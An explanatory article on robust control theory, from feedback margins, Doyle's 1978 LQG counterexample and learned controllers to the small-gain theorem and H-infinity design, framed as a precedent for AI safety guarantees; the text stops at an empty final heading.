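# Robust control theory and unmodeled dynamics as a precedent for conservative models

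## Feedback, models and model error

Robust control is the branch of control engineering that starts from an imperfect mathematical model of a system and proves that a controller works on every system within a stated distance of that model. Harold Black built the first negative-feedback amplifier at Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1927 because vacuum tubes drifted and distorted, and the founders of classical control theory, including Hendrik Bode and Harry Nyquist, also designed with such variation in mind. Much of the more mathematical work of the 1960s and 1970s did not account for it. *Feedback Control Theory* (Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum, 1990) dates the return to Bode's problem to the early 1980s, when researchers took it up with a definition of uncertainty they could use in calculations.

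People who want proofs about AI systems look to robust control because their proofs would also hold only relative to a mathematical model of the world, and nobody expects that model to be exact. For more than forty years, control engineers have proved results from models they knew to be wrong and used the resulting controllers in aircraft. That history is close to a track record for proposals such as guaranteed-safe AI.

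### The feedback loop

The running example is cruise control. The car is the *plant*, the physical system under control. Its input is the throttle and its output is the speed. The *controller* measures the speed, compares it with the speed the driver has set, and adjusts the throttle to reduce the difference. Hills and wind are *disturbances*, outside signals that act on the plant. Since the throttle changes the speed and the speed changes the throttle, the plant and controller form a closed loop, and one has to analyse them together.

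The physics is a balance of forces. Murray and Åström (2019), in *Cruise control*, set the mass times the acceleration equal to the engine's force minus gravity on the slope, rolling friction and air drag. Drag grows with the square of the speed and engine torque varies with engine speed, so the full equation is nonlinear, and designers usually replace it with a straight-line approximation around one operating point. For a 1600 kg car in fourth gear at 25 m/s, Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, arrive at

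dv/dt = −0.0142 v + 1.38 u

where v and u are now deviations from 25 m/s and from the throttle setting that holds it. This is the *nominal model*: the single simplified description from which the design starts. Their controller sets

u = 0.72 e + 0.18 ∫ e dt

where e is the speed error. A car that is 1 m/s too slow gets 0.72 of the full throttle range at once, and a further 0.18 for every second the error lasts. The second term keeps growing until the error is gone, which is why the car regains its set speed on a long hill instead of settling slightly below it. In a simulation at 20 m/s with a similar controller, Murray and Åström found that a hill steep enough to demand almost full throttle cost less than 1 m/s, and the car was back at its set speed after 20 seconds.

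A closed loop is *stable* if bounded disturbances produce only bounded errors. Combining the two equations above shows that any deviation of this car dies away as a mixture of e^(−0.43t) and e^(−0.58t), so the loop is stable. Feedback can also make a loop unstable. If the throttle acted several seconds late, the car would still be accelerating when it reached its set speed, the controller would then overcorrect, and the swings in speed could grow. Open-loop control of a stable car cannot produce these growing swings.

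### Frequency response, S and T

When the input to a stable linear system is a sine wave, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, though its size and timing may differ. The *transfer function* gives both changes for every frequency. For the car it is P(s) = 1.38/(s + 0.0142), which is the differential equation rewritten as algebra. Setting s = jω, where ω is the frequency in radians per second and j is the square root of −1, gives a complex number whose magnitude is the amplification and whose angle, the *phase*, is the shift in timing. At 1 rad/s, or one cycle every 6.3 seconds, varying the throttle by ±0.1 changes the speed by ±0.14 m/s, almost a quarter of a cycle late. At 10 rad/s the same variation changes the speed by a tenth as much, because the car's inertia smooths out fast changes. The largest amplification over all frequencies is the system's *gain*, which mathematicians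 call the H-infinity norm.

Transfer functions in series multiply. A signal that passes through the controller C and then the plant P therefore picks up the factor L = PC, the *loop gain* (an unfortunate name, since L carries phase as well as size). If r is the reference speed and y the actual speed, then e = r − y and y = Le, so e = r/(1 + L). Two functions follow from this:

- the *sensitivity* S = 1/(1 + L), which takes the reference to the error;
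- the *complementary sensitivity* T = L/(1 + L), which takes the reference to the output.

S and T have the same denominator, and their numerators add up to it, so S + T = 1 at every frequency for any controller. The magnitudes for the cruise control loop are as follows.

| Frequency (rad/s) | Size of L | Size of S | Size of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.35 | 3.5 | 0.33 | 1.14 |
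| 1 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.20 |

(The sizes do not add up to 1 because S and T are complex numbers with different phases.) Feedback also multiplies the effect of a disturbance by S. It removes 99 percent of the effect that long rolling hills have on the car's speed when they push on it at 0.05 rad/s, about one every two minutes, but only 1 percent of the effect of bumps at 5 rad/s. S is called the sensitivity function because a small relative error in P produces a relative change in T of S times that error. At 0.05 rad/s, a 10 percent error in the model of the car therefore changes the loop's response by about 0.1 percent. Feedback is attractive largely because it lets engineers build good machines using poor models.

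T has to be small for other reasons. It carries sensor noise into the output, and it determines how much error in the model the loop can bear. Since S + T = 1, no controller can make both small at the same frequency, and Doyle and colleagues call the tradeoff between them the main issue in design. The usual compromise makes S small at low frequencies, where the disturbances are, and T small at high frequencies, where the noise and the model error are. (A further law, the Bode integral, ties the values of S at different frequencies to one another.)

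### Margins

Suppose that L equals −1 at some frequency. A sine wave of that frequency goes round the loop and comes back the same size but upside down. The controller subtracts it from the reference, which turns it upright again, so the oscillation continues with no input. Engineers call −1 the *critical point*. They plot L(jω) as a curve in the complex plane, and Nyquist's criterion determines whether the closed loop is stable by counting how many times the curve winds round −1. The distance from the curve to −1 is therefore a natural measure of how much the plant can change before the loop becomes unstable.

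The *gain margin* is the factor by which L can grow before the loop becomes unstable. Some loops, including those of unstable aircraft, also become unstable if L shrinks too far. The *phase margin* is the extra lag the loop can tolerate at the frequency where L has size 1. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer) gives typical flight-control requirements as 6 decibels of gain, a factor of two, in either direction and 45 degrees of phase. A US military specification quoted in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) lists the reasons for requiring margins: errors in the model and its data, changes due to weather, manufacture, ageing and wear, and mistakes in maintenance.

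The gain and phase margins each measure tolerance to a change in one quantity alone, but in a real plant both can change at once. Åström and Murray construct a loop with a gain margin of 266 and a phase margin of 70 degrees whose curve still passes within 0.27 of the critical point and whose response oscillates badly. A modest change in gain and phase together would destabilize this loop, though neither change alone would. The shortest distance from the curve to −1 accounts for such combined changes. It is the smallest value of |1 + L|, which equals 1 divided by the peak of |S|, and Åström and Murray regard 0.5 to 0.8 as reasonable.

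On the nominal model, the cruise controller has a phase margin of 77 degrees, a distance to the critical point of 1 and an infinite gain margin, which means that no increase in the controller's gain would make the loop unstable. The infinite margin should not be trusted, because the model omits the delay between the throttle command and the engine's response. A delay of a fifth of a second reduces the gain margin to about 7.7, the phase margin to 65 degrees and the distance to 0.83. A delay of 1.31 seconds makes the loop unstable.

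### What the model leaves out

Engine lag is an example of *unmodeled dynamics*, real behaviour of the plant that the nominal model omits. With an *uncertain parameter*, such as the car's mass, the equation has the right form but one number in it is unknown, so the designer can test a range of values. Åström and Murray varied the mass from 1600 to 2000 kg, the gear from third to fifth and the speed from 10 to 40 m/s, and on a 3-degree slope the largest speed error stayed between 0.2 and 0.6 m/s. A designer can't test unmodeled dynamics this way because nobody has written down their equations.

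Doyle and colleagues distinguish a disturbance from model error by writing the plant as y = (P + Δ)u + n, where n is the disturbance and Δ is the error in the model. The disturbance adds to the output regardless of what the controller does. In a stable linear loop, a bounded disturbance can cause only a bounded error. The model error multiplies u, the controller's own signal, so it sits inside the loop and can make a stable loop unstable. Treating engine lag as noise is therefore a serious mistake, even if the lag is tiny.

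Two plants in Åström and Murray illustrate how small a destabilizing model error can look. The first is 100/(s + 1), and the second adds two lags of 0.025 seconds each. Their step responses are barely distinguishable on a graph, but with a simple feedback loop around each, the first is stable and the second is not. At 1 rad/s the two plants differ by 5 percent. At 40 rad/s the second responds half as strongly as the first and a quarter-cycle later, which brings its total lag to almost exactly half a cycle, where negative feedback becomes positive. The step test barely reveals this high-frequency difference because it mostly exercises low frequencies.

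Every physical part has some fast behaviour that its model omits. For example, a beam bends and rings, a resistor stops being a pure resistance, and a computer takes time to compute. Only fast inputs excite these effects, so a model that omits them can still be excellent at low frequency. If a model neglects a delay of τ seconds, its relative error at frequency ω is 2|sin(ωτ/2)|. For a delay of 0.1 seconds, the error is 10 percent at 1 rad/s, 96 percent at 10 rad/s and 200 percent at 31 rad/s. Adding detail to the model raises the frequency at which it fails, but some faster effect always remains unmodeled.

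Models also fail for large signals. The linear car model implies that full extra throttle, held long enough, would add 97 m/s (350 km/h) to the speed. Hardly any models come with a statement of the inputs for which they hold, and Lehtomaki and colleagues remark that systems theory has no "truth in modeling" law.

### The form of the guarantee

Robust control handles this by replacing the single model with a set. The *uncertainty set* contains the nominal model and every plant that differs from it by no more than an assumed limit, the *error bound*. For unmodeled dynamics, the bound usually restricts only the size of the relative error at each frequency, and it is tighter where the model is more accurate. Engineers call this deliberately crude description *unstructured uncertainty*. Doyle and colleagues use such a set to cover a plant with an unknown delay of up to 0.1 seconds. At 10 rad/s,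 the set also includes plants that respond almost two and a half times as strongly as the nominal model and plants that respond in the wrong direction, although such a delay does neither. A controller that must also work for these impossible plants may have to perform worse on the possible ones. Engineers accept this loss of performance, called *conservatism*, because the set is simple enough to prove things about.

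Every guarantee in the field then has the same logical form:

for every plant in the uncertainty set, the closed loop has the property.

If the property is stability, the guarantee is called *robust stability*. *Uncertainty (in) modelling* notes that, by convention, the controller is fixed. It has to work for the whole set without identifying which member it is controlling.

An error Δ in the plant shifts L by CΔ. If Δ is stable and the shift is smaller than the distance |1 + L| at every frequency, the curve cannot reach the critical point, and the loop stays stable. Dividing by |L| turns this into a limit on the relative error, which must stay below 1/|T|. (The small-gain theorem gives the same limit.) For the car, Åström and Murray calculate that the model may be wrong by up to 87 percent at 0.35 rad/s, where the limit is tightest, and by a factor of 5.1 at 5 rad/s. They conclude that the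 fast behaviour of the transmission does not matter for this design. The test is only slightly conservative here, since it certifies pure delays up to about 1.28 seconds and the loop can tolerate 1.31.

The theorem guarantees that the loop is stable if the car's relative error lies under that curve. Whoever uses it has to assume that the error does lie there, and no theorem about transfer functions can prove this, because the car is not a transfer function. If the engine had a two-second lag, the assumption would be false and the car would surge back and forth, though the theorem would still be true. A single measurement outside the set refutes the assumption, but measurements inside the set can't prove it, however many there are, because the car might behave differently at a frequency, temperature or age that nobody tried. Doyle and colleagues say that the engineer will always have to make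 a "leap of faith", and that good technique only makes it more manageable.

The error set so far is a *worst-case* description. It specifies which errors can happen but not how often, and the guarantee must hold for the worst of them, however rare. Critics have long found this too rigid and conservative, and a *probabilistic* branch of the field instead puts a distribution over the errors and requires the property to hold with, say, 99.9 percent probability. This can permit a noticeably better controller, because the design no longer has to handle every rare combination of errors. It also requires more knowledge, because a distribution contains more information than a bound. An engineer can estimate the distribution of a car's mass by weighing cars, but it is much less clear what to sample for engine dynamics that nobody modeled. Choosing a convenient distribution there adds an assumption,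 perhaps a worse one than the bound it replaced.

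## Optimal controllers that fail under small model errors

Long before this, control engineers used probability to describe disturbances, but not the model. From the late 1950s they used computers to find the controller that performed best on average for a given plant and given noise. Bernhardsson and Åström's *Control System Design* lists the method's advantages: it is automatic, it handles plants with many inputs and outputs, and its optimum shows the best performance any controller could achieve. Engineers in the space programme and in aircraft design, who often had good models, adopted it. But the method does not allow for errors in the model, and Doyle's *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (1978) gives an example in which the optimal controller tolerates almost no model error.

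### What LQR and the Kalman filter minimise

The *state* of a plant is the set of numbers that, together with the future inputs, fixes its future behaviour. For the linear car model it is the speed alone, and for a pendulum it is the angle and the rate of swing. The *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR) is the controller that brings the state back to zero at the lowest total cost, where the cost adds up squared deviations and squared inputs over all future time. For the car the cost is

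∫ (q v² + u²) dt

and the designer chooses q. With q = 0.25, a speed error of 1 m/s costs as much as half the throttle range. The best controller is then u = −0.49 v. A hundredfold increase in q makes errors dearer relative to throttle and raises the factor to 5.0.

LQR assumes that the model is exact and needs the whole state at every moment, but sensors usually measure only part of the state, with noise. The *Kalman filter* estimates the whole state by running the model alongside the plant with the same input. It continually corrects the estimate in proportion to the difference between the measured and predicted outputs. This minimises the mean squared error of the estimate if the model is exact and the noise on the plant and in the sensor is random with known strength.

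The *linear quadratic Gaussian* (LQG) controller applies the LQR feedback to the filter's estimate. If all the assumptions hold, no other controller has a lower average cost. Engineers can also design the feedback and the filter separately, a result known as the separation principle.

### The LQR margins

LQR turned out to be robust, although it was not designed to be. Rudolf Kalman proved in 1964 that |1 + L| is at least 1 at every frequency for a single-input LQR loop, so the curve of L stays at least a distance of 1 from the critical point.

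The curve of L stays at least 1 away from −1, which guarantees two margins. Where L has size 1, the curve crosses the unit circle around the origin. The points on that circle at distance exactly 1 from −1 each form an equilateral triangle with −1 and the origin, so any crossing is at least 60 degrees around the circle from −1, and the phase margin is at least 60 degrees. The curve also can't cross the real axis between −2 and 0. Raising the gain therefore never moves a crossing through −1, and lowering it can do so only when the gain has fallen to half its nominal value or less. The loop is stable for any gain above that.

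Engineers still rely on these margins. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026), about an unwanted rolling oscillation of aircraft, cites them as an advantage of LQR because they hold at every flight condition a production design must cover.

The guarantee's main condition is that the sensors report the full state. If there are several inputs, the cost must also penalise each one separately; Lehtomaki and colleagues construct a two-input LQR with arbitrarily small margins when it does not. The theorem also assumes continuous time. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) give a discrete-time LQR example, with a penalty ρ on the input, where a fractional gain increase of 2√ρ is enough to destabilise the system, which is 2 percent for ρ = 0.0001.

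Even in continuous time, the inequality can't hold at all frequencies for a physical loop. Lehtomaki and colleagues point out that it requires L to fall off no faster than 1/ω at high frequency, while real systems fall off at least as fast as 1/ω². In the car example, both controllers have phase margins of just over 90 degrees on the nominal model, but they tolerate very different delays. The one with q = 0.25 tolerates 2.4 seconds, and the one with q = 25 tolerates only 0.23 seconds, because it acts at ten times the frequency, where a given delay adds ten times as much phase lag.

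### The 1978 counterexample

The question left open was whether any of these margins survive when a Kalman filter supplies the state. The whole abstract of Doyle's note reads "There are none." Its plant has two states, one input and one output:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here w is random noise of intensity σ that pushes on both states, v is sensor noise of intensity 1, and m is the strength of the actuator. The model has m = 1. The cost is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². Solving the two optimisation problems gives the controller

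u = −f × (estimate of x₁ + estimate of x₂), with f = 2 + √(4 + q),

and a filter that corrects both estimates by d times the gap in the measurement, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Plant and controller together have a fourth-order characteristic polynomial, and the loop can be stable only if all its coefficients are positive. The constant one is

1 + (1 − m) d f.

If q = σ = 60, then √64 = 8, so d = f = 10 and the coefficient is 1 + 100(1 − m), which reaches zero at m = 1.01. An actuator 1 percent stronger than modeled therefore makes the optimal loop unstable. If both states were measured, the same feedback with f = 10 would be stable for every m above 0.2.

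The failure is visible in the steady state. A constant input u holds this plant in balance at y = mu, and the controller responds to a constant y with u = (100/101) y. Each pass around the loop therefore multiplies an offset by 100m/101. At m = 1.01 the factor is exactly 1, so the loop can stay at any offset indefinitely, and for larger m the offset grows. In the terms of the previous section, L at m = 1 is −100/101 at zero frequency, which is about 0.01 from the critical point, compared with the 0.5 to 0.8 that Åström and Murray consider reasonable.

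The coefficient of the linear term, d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df, must be positive too, which requires m above 0.92. That condition is necessary but not sufficient, and the full stability test puts the lower limit at 0.93. The same test gives these ranges for other weights:

| q = σ | d = f | Values of m for which the loop is stable |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 4 | 0.924 to 1.062 |
| 1 | 4.24 | 0.921 to 1.056 |
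| 60 | 10 | 0.930 to 1.010 |
| 10,000 | 102 | 0.990 to 1.0001 |

No choice of q and σ gives a design that tolerates an actuator more than 6.25 percent too strong. The upper margin is 1/(df), so it shrinks when either parameter increases. A larger q, which corresponds to a demand for smaller deviations, raises f, and a larger σ, which corresponds to stronger disturbances, raises d. Doyle remarked that, according to control folklore, both changes were recommended ways to make a design less sensitive.

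The noise model does not protect against a wrong value of the gain m, which is a model error rather than a disturbance. The controller minimizes the cost averaged over all possible histories of the noises w and v, but in every one of those histories the input u has exactly the effect that the model gives it. The filter's copy of the plant also uses m = 1. Lehtomaki and colleagues show that LQG would keep the LQR margins if this copy changed whenever the plant did, but the copy can't be changed to match an error that the designer doesn't know about.

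The stability margin remains poor without the example's peculiar noise, in which the same w hits both states equally. With noise on x₂ alone and q = σ = 1, the loop is stable only for m between 0.91 and 1.08. Doyle noted that the problem doesn't require an unstable plant either. Lehtomaki and colleagues reproduce a published LQG design with a phase margin under 10 degrees and warn that such designs can look quite reasonable in the time domain. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) reports the same problem at LIGO, where every LQG controller that beat the hand-tuned one on both performance measures had a poor phase margin. The margin shrank as the design put more weight on the distance at which the detector can pick up merging neutron stars. The paper's remedy was an H-infinity bound, the subject of the next section.

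Many LQG controllers have good margins, and some have better ones than the corresponding LQR. The counterexample shows only that LQG does not guarantee good margins, so designers have to check them for each design, as Bode's generation did.

### The first repairs

By 1978 some practitioners already knew that LQG control had problems. In *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, Safonov and Fan (1997) recall a classified study in which an LQG controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study on the F-8C Crusader aircraft also had disappointing results, and its report recommended using common sense to modify the "pure" design. According to Safonov and Fan, by 1975 most doctoral students in control no longer studied the classical methods in which stability margins were central.

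At the end of the note, Doyle suggested repairing this by designing the filter for *fictitious noise* that the real system doesn't have. Adding more noise to both states at once shrinks the margin, as the table shows, but adding it only to x₂, where the input enters, widens it. With q = 1, raising the intensity of the noise on x₂ from 1 to a million widens the stable range of m from 0.91–1.08 to 0.52–6.05, close to the LQR range of everything above 0.47. The filter's estimate then depends much less on the predicted effect of u and much more on the measurement.

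*Robustness with observers* (Doyle and Stein, 1979) turned this into a systematic procedure called *loop transfer recovery*. As the fictitious noise grows without limit, the loop approaches the one LQR would give with full measurement and recovers its margins, but it also becomes more sensitive to sensor noise. In the example just given, the factor by which the filter corrects x₂ rises from 4.6 to about 1,050, and the same factor multiplies the sensor noise. The lecture notes *LQG/Loop Transfer Recovery (LTR)* describe the result as neither a conventional optimal control problem nor even a stochastic design method, since the noise intensities have become tuning parameters.

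Recovery also has limits that tuning cannot remove. It works only for *minimum-phase* plants, which excludes, for example, plants that first move the wrong way when the input changes. Lehtomaki and colleagues note that it restores the margins at the plant's input or at its output, but not necessarily at both. They also warn that the recovered margins are inadequate if the gains are so high that the loop still acts at frequencies where the plant's phase is completely unknown, because a 60-degree margin does not protect against a 180-degree error.

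Loop transfer recovery still starts with a controller that is optimal for one exact model, then adjusts it to tolerate model error. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, researchers moved to methods that include model error in the design problem from the start. George Zames introduced H-infinity control in 1981, and in 1982 Doyle named the structured singular value, which measures how well a system tolerates errors in several parts of the model at once.

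### Learned controllers

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and reward and need not use a model at all, so one might hope that it would avoid a failure caused by relying on one. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on the 1978 plant, with a controller that acts every 0.1 seconds and with q = σ = 1000. The exact LQG optimum is stable for gains between 0.9802 and 1.0007. Their learner adjusted four numbers in a general controller by gradient ascent on the reward, from 30,000 random starting points. The best result cost 8 percent more than the optimum and was stable for gains between 0.9633 and 1.0109, with a phase margin of a third of a degree. (They computed the rewards and gradients exactly, so this is what a learner with unlimited data would find.)

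The fragility therefore comes from the objective. Any method that minimises this cost on this plant ends up near the same controller, and the learned one was slightly more robust only because it was slightly less optimal. Such a controller could be unstable on the real machine if it was trained in simulation, or on the next robot off the production line if it was trained on a single robot.

Increasing the process noise in training reduces the margins further on this example. Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiplied the input by a random factor during training, up to 40 percent above or below 1. This perturbation acts through u, as an error in m does. Larger perturbations increased both the margins and the cost. They found the same tradeoff on a simplified model of a flexible aircraft.

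Roboticists call training on many randomly varied models "domain randomization". In *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) found that drawing new systems at every training step gives better and more consistent controllers than reusing a fixed collection. Their result is for LQR, where the learner sees the full state, so it doesn't settle the LQG case. Domain randomization also minimises an average over the models, which does not guarantee stability on each of them.

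For LQG, Lee and colleagues proved a lower bound on the expected extra cost of any algorithm that turns a fixed set of recorded experiments into one linear controller. With enough experiments, this extra cost is at least H/(4·I·N) for the worst plant close to the nominal one. N is the number of experiments, I is the information each gives about the unknown parameter, and H measures how steeply the cost rises when the designer gets that parameter wrong. In their discrete-time version of the 1978 example, the sensor noise and the penalty on control both equal ρ. As ρ shrinks, the best controller's cost and I both approach constants, but H grows as ρ^(−3/2). Making ρ a hundred times smaller thus requires a thousand times as many experiments for the same extra cost, even though the sensor is less noisy. A variant with a stable plant behaves the same way.

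Experiments with less idealized systems show at least the same trend. *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (2021) reports on controllers that learned to balance a pole on a cart from camera images. When more of the cart and pole was hidden from view, learning took more data and the final controllers performed worse.

The lower bound assumes that the learner can represent the true plant. Lee and colleagues also consider a learner whose model fixes one actuator coefficient at a value wrong by ε. As data accumulate, the learner estimates the remaining parameter correctly but still incurs an extra cost proportional to ε²H. More data cannot reduce this cost, and it exceeds any given limit when ρ is small enough, however small ε is.

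## The small-gain theorem and H-infinity design

If more data can't remove an error in the model, the design has to allow for it. The standard method rests on the small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966, twelve years before Doyle's counterexample. The theorem uses only one number for each part of a loop, its gain.

### The small-gain theorem

Measure the size of a signal u by the square root of its energy, ‖u‖ = √(∫u² dt). The gain of a system is then the largest ratio of output size to input size. For a stable linear system this equals the peak of the frequency response, the H-infinity norm. Any signal of finite energy is a mixture of sine waves whose energies add up, and the system enlarges none of them by more than the peak. A long burst at the peak frequency comes as close to that limit as one likes. (The H stands for the mathematician G. H. Hardy. Kwakernaak (1993), in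 *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization*, calls the name "somewhat unfortunate".)

Suppose that two stable systems G and H, with gains g and h, feed each other. The theorem is that the loop is stable if gh < 1. To prove it, let outside signals r₁ and r₂ enter the loop, so that the inputs to G and H are

e₁ = r₁ + He₂ and e₂ = r₂ + Ge₁.

The definition of gain gives ‖e₁‖ ≤ ‖r₁‖ + h‖e₂‖ and ‖e₂‖ ≤ ‖r₂‖ + g‖e₁‖. Substituting the second inequality into the first gives

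(1 − gh)‖e₁‖ ≤ ‖r₁‖ + h‖r₂‖.

If gh < 1, dividing by 1 − gh bounds the signal in the loop in terms of the signals that entered it. (A full proof applies these steps up to a finite time, where every size is finite, and then lets the time grow.) With gains of 0.5 and 1.6, for example, a signal has at most 80 percent of its original size after one trip round the loop, at most 64 percent after two, and so on, so the total is at most five times the original.

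The proof doesn't depend on whether the returning signal adds to the original or cancels it. It doesn't use linearity either, so the theorem also has nonlinear versions.

Engineers apply the small-gain theorem to the loop through which the model error acts. Applying it directly to the plant and its controller would require the loop gain |L| to stay below 1 at every frequency, and feedback that weak hardly reduces errors.

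### The test for model error

The true plant can be written as P(1 + ΔW), where P is the nominal model. The *weight* W expresses the error bound as a transfer function, so |W| is the largest relative error allowed at each frequency. Δ represents everything the designer doesn't know, and can be any stable system with a gain of at most 1.

Let p be the signal that comes out of Δ. It adds to the nominal plant's output v, and the controller reacts to the sum, so v = −L(v + p). Solving for v gives v = −Tp. This signal passes through W and enters Δ again. The model error therefore sees a loop with two parts, Δ and −WT, and since the gain of Δ is at most 1, the loop is stable if

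|W T| < 1 at every frequency.

This is the limit 1/|T| from the first section, reached without drawing any curves.

As an example, take a motor-driven table whose speed follows the command u, so its position is the integral of u and P = 1/s. The controller commands a speed of k times the position error. On this model every positive k is stable and the error dies away as e^(−kt), so the model offers no reason to stop raising k. The real motor, however, responds up to 0.1 seconds late. The relative error due to a delay τ never exceeds ωτ, so W = 0.1s is a valid weight. Here T = k/(s + k), and

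|W T| = 0.1 k ω / √(ω² + k²),

which climbs towards 0.1k as the frequency rises. The test certifies every k below 10.

The true limit on k for this plant follows from the phase lag at ω = k, where L has size 1. The integrator contributes a quarter-cycle of lag there, and the delay contributes 0.1k radians. The loop becomes unstable when the total reaches half a cycle, at k = (π/2)/0.1, or about 15.7. The test therefore rejects every k between 10 and 15.7, although the delay would not destabilize the loop at any of these values.

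### Why the test is exact and still conservative

The test passes exactly when the controller stabilizes every plant in the uncertainty set. To see why a failed test means that some plant is not stabilized, suppose |WT| reaches 1 at some frequency. A pure delay has gain 1 at every frequency, and adjusting its length can give it any phase at that one. With a suitable delay as Δ, the signal returns at full size and in phase, so the loop oscillates forever and the controller does not stabilize that plant.

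With k = 12, |WT| reaches 1 at 18.1 rad/s, and a plant in the set makes the loop lose stability. Its position is the integral of u plus a tenth of the value u had 0.206 seconds earlier. At 18.1 rad/s it responds a quarter-cycle later than the nominal model and 1.51 times as strongly. A motor delay of 0.087 seconds also produces a quarter-cycle of lag at that frequency, but it doesn't amplify the response. The set still includes the first plant because the weight bounds only the size of the error, not its phase.

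A better weight recovers much of the loss. The line 0.1ω keeps rising with frequency, but the error due to a delay never exceeds 2. The table compares four descriptions of the same delay.

| Description of the delay | Certified k below | Longest constant delay tolerated at that k |
|---|---|---|
| W = 0.1s | 10 | 0.157 s |
| W = 3.46s/(s + 34.6), which levels off | 14.1 | 0.112 s |
| Exact largest error at each frequency | 14.8 | 0.106 s |
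| The delay itself, with its phase | 15.7 | 0.100 s |

The last 6 percent comes from discarding phase alone. The crude weight has the advantage of remaining valid if the delay varies between 0 and 0.1 seconds in any pattern, as it might on a busy network. The other rows assume a constant delay.

The loss can be far worse when only one number is uncertain. For example, a lightly damped spring might be modeled as 1/(s² + 0.2s + 100), with a resonance at 10 rad/s, when its true resonance is at 10.5. The shift produces a relative error of 488 percent at the true resonance. A controller that opposes the velocity, u = −2 dy/dt, only adds damping, so it works for a spring of any stiffness. With this controller, however, the test allows an error of only 120 percent at that frequency. Kwakernaak therefore recommends the test mainly for high-frequency unmodeled dynamics, where the real errors fill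 the set densely. The test is also conservative for structured uncertainty, in which separate errors enter at known places. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on robust stability call the small-gain condition "far from necessary" there.

The weight also limits the loss of performance. A model error changes the sensitivity from S to S/(1 + ΔWT), so its magnitude is at most |S|/(1 − |WT|). With k = 5 in the table example, |S| can rise from 0.20 to 0.22 at 1 rad/s. At 5 rad/s it can rise from 0.71 to 1.09, so a loop designed to reduce disturbances at that frequency may slightly amplify them.

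### From a test to a design method

H-infinity synthesis searches for a controller that passes such tests. It goes back to Zames's 1979 conference paper and 1981 journal article. He sought the stabilizing controller with the lowest possible peak of |W₁S|, where the weight W₁ is large at the frequencies where errors matter most. This controller protects against the most harmful disturbance of a given energy, whereas LQG minimizes an average.

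On its own, this problem doesn't yield usable controllers. Zames showed that the sensitivity can be made arbitrarily small for minimum-phase plants, as Kwakernaak (1982), in *A condition for robust stabilizability*, reports. For the table with W₁ = 1/(s + 1), the peak of |W₁S| is 1/(1 + k), so the best k is infinite, although k = 16 already makes the real table unstable. Minimizing |WT| alone fails in the opposite direction. If the plant is stable, the most robust controller is the one that does nothing. Practical designs therefore penalize several closed-loop responses at once:

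1. The designer chooses weights for the errors, the control effort and the model error.
2. The designer combines the plant and all the weights into one system, the *generalised plant*. Its inputs are the control u and a vector w of everything from outside, such as disturbances and sensor noise. Its outputs are the measurement y and a vector z of everything that should stay small.
3. For a trial number γ, software determines whether any stabilizing controller keeps the gain from w to z below γ.
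4. If one exists, the software lowers γ, and otherwise it raises it. Halving the interval each time (*bisection*) soon brings γ as close to its lowest possible value as the designer wants.

For a long time, the third step was the difficult one. A solution from 1984 required several matrix equations of increasing size and tended to produce very complicated controllers. *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* (Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis, 1989) reduced the step to two *Riccati equations*, which are quadratic equations with a matrix as the unknown. One, with solution X, is for control with full information, and the other, with solution Y, is for estimation. A suitable controller exists exactly when both equations have solutions of the right kind (stabilizing, with no negative eigenvalues) and the largest eigenvalue of XY is below γ². The controller then has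 no more states than the generalised plant.

The table has only one state, so its Riccati equations are ordinary quadratics. Let

dx/dt = u + 5w₁, y = x + w₂, z = (5x, u).

The two fives are the weights. The first makes disturbances strong relative to sensor noise, and the second makes position errors expensive relative to control effort. The delay needs no weight of its own here. The response of u to the sensor noise w₂ is −sT, and 0.1 times its size is exactly |WT|, so any design with γ below 10 passes the delay test. The two Riccati equations turn out to be the same:

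X²(1 − 25/γ²) = 25 and Y²(1 − 25/γ²) = 25.

They have solutions only if γ is above 5. Bisection between 5 and 10 begins as follows.

| γ | XY | γ² | Does a controller exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.3 | 100 | yes |
| 7.5 | 45.0 | 56.3 | yes |
| 6.25 | 69.4 | 39.1 | no |
| 6.875 | 53.1 | 47.3 | no |

The search converges to γ = 7.07. At γ = 10 the formulas give the controller 50/(s + 13), and as γ falls towards its limit the controller approaches a plain gain of k = 7.07. The gain from w to z is then 7.07 at every frequency. A flat response is typical of H-infinity optima, because a peak can usually be lowered by accepting a higher gain at other frequencies. The small-gain test certifies this controller for delays up to 0.14 seconds, though the loop actually stays stable up to 0.22 seconds. If the designer had set both weights to 10, the lowest γ would have been 14.1, and the resulting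 gain, k = 14.1, would have failed the delay test with W = 0.1s. The designer would then have had to accept larger position errors or find a better description of the delay.

Doyle, Glover and colleagues point out that the same equations occur in game theory. One player picks the disturbance to make z large, and the other picks the control to keep it small. The controller resembles an LQG controller, but its estimator estimates the state as if the worst disturbance were acting on the plant. As γ goes to infinity, this assumption loses its effect and the controller becomes the LQG controller, which for the table is 25/(s + 10).

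Software now does all of this except choose the weights. Kaminer, Khargonekar and Robel, who used the method for a Boeing autopilot in 1989, said that converting their specifications into an H-infinity problem was the most interesting and difficult step. The optimum is only as good as that conversion, because the algorithm has no other information about what the aircraft should do or how wrong the model might be.

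### The gap metric and loop shaping

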